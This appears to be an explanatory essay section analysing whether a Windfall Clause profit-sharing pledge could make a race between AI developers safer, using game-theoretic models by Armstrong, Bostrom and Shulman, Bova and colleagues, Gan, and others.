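Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the AP that the "real test" would come if public benefit became costly. The AP also noted that Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus. The motto wasn't legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it.

Google did keep its other promise from that year, to give 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation. That promise was specific, easy to check, and small enough for shareholders to barely notice, unlike the 20% of additional profits that a developer would owe after a windfall.

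## Could a likely leader gain from signing?

The fourth reply to the critic is that a likely leader could gain from signing if the pledge made the AI race safer, because a disaster would destroy the windfall for everyone, including the winner. Goodwill and easier hiring may not grow as fast as a leader's expected cost, but the developer most likely to win also gains most from preventing a disaster. In the model behind this reply, a leader signs if its nearest rival is close behind and refuses if that rival is far behind.

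### Why a close race is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

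A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. Its value to the losing teams depends on their enmity, *e*, which is how much they mind a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. At 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up gets about *s* − Δ by overtaking and (1 − *e*) × *s* by accepting defeat. It accepts defeat as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its lead.

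When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to the runner-up than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader therefore takes a 60% risk of disaster, even though it is certain to finish first.

### How sharing the prize makes the race safer

Bova and colleagues added a Windfall Clause to this race, under which the winner gives away a pledged share of the prize, τ. Donation enmity, *e*<sub>wc</sub>, is how bad a developer considers it for the prize to go to good causes, compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.3, a developer values a donated dollar at 70 cents, whichever developer donates it.

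Suppose again that enmity is 0.5. A developer that loses values the outcome at 0.7 if the winner's money goes to good causes and at 0.5 if the winner keeps it. The pledge therefore makes losing less bad and winning slightly less attractive. This gives the runner-up less reason to cut safety to get ahead, so the leader can take more precautions without losing.

If the leader's safety without a pledge is *s*, the smallest pledge that brings full safety is

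τ = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *e*<sub>wc</sub> × *s*)

With a lead of 0.2, this pledge is 0.6/0.88, or about 68% of the windfall, and it brings full safety. The leader's payoff doubles from 0.40 to about 0.80, and the rival's more than triples from 0.20 to about 0.64. A pledge of 30% would raise safety only to 0.52 and the leader's payoff to 0.47. A pledge of 100% would also bring full safety, but the leader's payoff would be only 0.70.

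This is an exception to the critic's argument. The leader is certain to win and owe the money, so its expected cost is as high as possible. It signs anyway because the pledge removes a 60% chance of losing everything.

### Why a leader far in front refuses

A leader with a lead of 0.6 already chooses full safety, because the runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, and it does better by accepting defeat. A pledge therefore can't make the race any safer, and pledging 20% lowers the leader's payoff from 1 to 0.94. The rival still gains, because it would rather the leader donate some of the money than keep it all.

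| Leader's lead | Safety without a pledge | Pledged share | Leader's payoff, before and after | Rival's payoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 49% | 0.60, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 26% | 0.80, 0.92 | 0.40, 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.54 |

The pledges in the first three rows are the smallest that bring full safety, and Bova and colleagues show that the leader also likes them best. These pledges shrink as the lead grows, so a more secure leader will offer less.

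The rival gains in every row. Bova and colleagues show that any pledge that benefits the leader also benefits the other developers, because they get the extra safety and losing becomes less bad for them. The leader is therefore the one to persuade, and a campaign that collects laggards' signatures first still has the harder task ahead.

Even in a close race, the leader gains from signing only if it places some value on donated money. With a lead of 0.2, it signs only if it values a donated dollar at 29 cents or more. If developers placed no value on donations, the pledge would reduce the payoffs from winning and losing in the same proportion, and no developer would change its level of safety.

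Whether developers meet that condition depends partly on what a disaster would do. If it would kill a developer's owners, even selfish owners would much rather give the money away than die. But they would probably also rather see a rival win safely than die, so their enmity would be low and the race would be fairly safe without a pledge. If the disaster only led governments to ban the technology, which the model also allows, selfish owners would lose the money either way and have little reason to sign.

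### Early and late pledges

Bova and colleagues' main example of an early pledge has two firms with an enmity of 0.5, each equally likely to have a capability anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is about 23%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge their entire windfall, the danger disappears and each gets 0.70, assuming they value a donated dollar at 70 cents. They gain from pledging as long as they value it at about 60 cents or more.

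Only a pledge of the whole windfall guarantees full safety in advance, because the firms might turn out to be tied. The rates in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule are much lower, at 20% to 50%.

More competitors make the race more dangerous and the pledge more attractive. By the same formulas, five firms would face a 45% chance of disaster and would sign even if they valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents. At that value, they would sign despite liking the donations less than a rival's victory.

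Once firms know who is ahead, they can tailor a pledge to the actual lead, so they usually need to give away less. Bova and colleagues found that these late pledges are often easier to agree on than early ones. They also concluded that firms rarely want to withdraw from an early pledge after learning who is ahead, although the winner would like to weaken it.

The paper's example doesn't support that conclusion. A leader that has pledged everything gets 0.70. Without the pledge, it would get Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. It therefore prefers to keep the pledge only if its lead is 0.35 or less. In the two-firm example, the lead exceeds 0.35 in 68% of races. In 56% of races, the leader is so far ahead that it would refuse any pledge.

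The claim rests on comparing the average conditions under which firms would accept early and late pledges. This is a problem because a leader may be willing to sign a small new pledge and still want to escape a large old one. The claim holds up better when many firms are racing and cutting safety matters more. With five firms and capabilities between 0 and 1, the leader would want to withdraw only about 12% of the time.

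So the reply is weakest in the case that worries the critic most, where a developer signs early, gains a large lead and then has to be forced to pay.

### Making each signature depend on the others

Bova and colleagues avoid one-sided pledges by using an assurance contract, under which no developer owes anything until every competitor has signed. Each developer then compares a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has.

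If the lead is 0.2 but developers value a donated dollar at 55 cents instead of 70, the smallest pledge that brings full safety becomes 73%. The table extends the model to pledges by only one developer, using the same rule for when the runner-up overtakes.

| Who has a binding pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Only the leader | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
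| Only the rival | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The leader does best if only the rival pledges, which gives it a reason not to sign. A laggard that has promised away most of its winnings has less reason to take risks to overtake, so the leader can be more careful without giving up anything itself. The critic's argument overlooks that a laggard's pledge can therefore benefit the public even if the laggard never pays anything.

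An assurance contract takes that option away. The leader must choose between the first and last rows, and it signs because 0.67 is better than 0.40. Laggards also can no longer advertise a binding pledge that the leader hasn't made. They can still sign the conditional offer without giving anything up, but the public can easily check whether the contract has taken effect.

The drawback of a conditional pledge is that every developer gets a veto. If a leader with a lead of 0.6 refuses, nobody else has to pay, and the public loses the pledges the others would have made. A laggard that expects to benefit could also hold out for better terms. If developers in the earlier ten-developer example were no more willing to sign than before, all ten would sign only about once in 26,000 tries. They should be more willing to sign a conditional pledge, but getting all of them to sign would still be difficult.

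The contract could instead require signatures from only the few leading developers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something similar for employees, who would promise to stop advancing AI for some months if enough of their colleagues at every frontier laboratory promised the same. The staff of any one laboratory could still block the pause if too few of them signed.

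Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, suggested another way to attract signatures: the organizer pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a person who would pay $80 towards a project worth $100 to him gains $20 if it goes ahead and collects the bonus if it doesn't. He should therefore sign regardless of what he expects others to do. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that these bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments.

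A bonus wouldn't persuade a leader that is far ahead. If every other developer has signed, the leader's signature brings the contract into force, so the leader gets no bonus and loses money. Tabarrok's contract is for people who would gain from a project but hope that others will pay for it, and this leader wouldn't gain.

### More than one winner, and less danger

Bova and colleagues assume that one firm takes the whole prize and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes the first assumption. In its model, three equal laboratories compete for a large prize, but each also has a business that it keeps if it loses. In the main scenario, they race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from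 a published scenario and didn't estimate them from data.

Gan's model does not include a pledge, but Gan tests a smaller prize. If the prize is a third as large and the other businesses keep their value, the laboratories slow down and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 49%. A binding pledge by all three laboratories to give away two-thirds of the prize would have the same effect, even if they placed no value on the donations. By Gan's payoff formula, each laboratory would be about a third better off, because its better chance of survival is worth more than what it gives away.

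This result depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe without a pledge were 25%, the same pledge would leave each laboratory worse off even if it eliminated the danger. A company could also earn a windfall by selling chips or software that carries little risk of disaster, and a pledge would then only cost it money.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also found that higher risk encourages restraint. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm can gain by changing course alone), and the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. If the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and a leader may pause to let safety research catch up even while its rival races. At intermediate risk, the firms could end up racing or holding back.

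In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down without sharing any benefits, which makes a pledge look less necessary when the danger is greatest. A pledge might help most when risk is moderate, by making restraint more attractive to firms that are undecided about slowing down. When risk is low, firms would have little reason to sign one.

### Secrecy, cheating and who spends the money

The model's formula for safety also assumes that developers know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In the two-firm example, the chance of disaster is zero if neither firm knows even its own capability, about 19% if each knows only its own, and about 23% if each knows both. In the first case, a pledge could not reduce the risk any further.

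Real developers are closest to the middle case, which Bova and colleagues left out of their analysis of late pledges. Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In June 2026, when discussing a possible pause in AI development, Anthropic similarly warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, according to Quartz (2026).

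Developers must also expect the winner to pay if the pledge is to have its full effect on safety. In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and the pledge was 68%. If both developers think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will keep its promise, the pledge affects their choices as much as a 34% pledge they were sure would be kept, and safety rises to 0.54 instead of 1. Doubts about enforcement therefore threaten both the public's money and the safety that was supposed to persuade the leader to sign.

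Related models give mixed evidence on how much one developer can achieve alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that firms may keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good, partly because a rival's disaster would hurt them whether they competed or not. But if one firm could credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

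Gan estimates that when one of three laboratories almost stops its research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slowed as much as the first, the chance would fall to 6%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of the possible reduction.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for revising its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint agreement on safety controls and audits at the White House that September, but Gan points out that the agreement sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The agreement also doesn't commit them to share the gains from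 winning.

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. A detailed pact among competitors about when to release products might violate American antitrust law, according to Lawfare. A joint pledge to donate profits may be easier to defend because it doesn't directly restrict what anyone sells, though its supporters would be wise not to describe it as a way to slow competition.

Laggards may be harder to persuade than Bova and colleagues suggest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two countries deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligent AI. A smaller advantage for the winner made a joint pause easier to sustain, which supports the idea of sharing the prize. But in some cases the leader paused while the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, kept racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*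 (2026) also links falling behind to riskier choices, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and each player's risks affected only that player.

Finally, Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the winner's managers might choose the causes. Technology executives often disagree about politics, so a loser might hate to see a rival's managers spend trillions of dollars on their own favourite projects.

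In the example with a lead of 0.2 and a pledge of 68%, suppose the winner values a donated dollar at 90 cents and the loser values it at 30 cents. The pledge then makes losing worse, and the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33. The essay suggests fixing the beneficiaries in advance and having every developer choose the same ones. In the model, that choice matters to the leader as well as the public, because the leader can be more careful only if its rivals are content with where the money goes.
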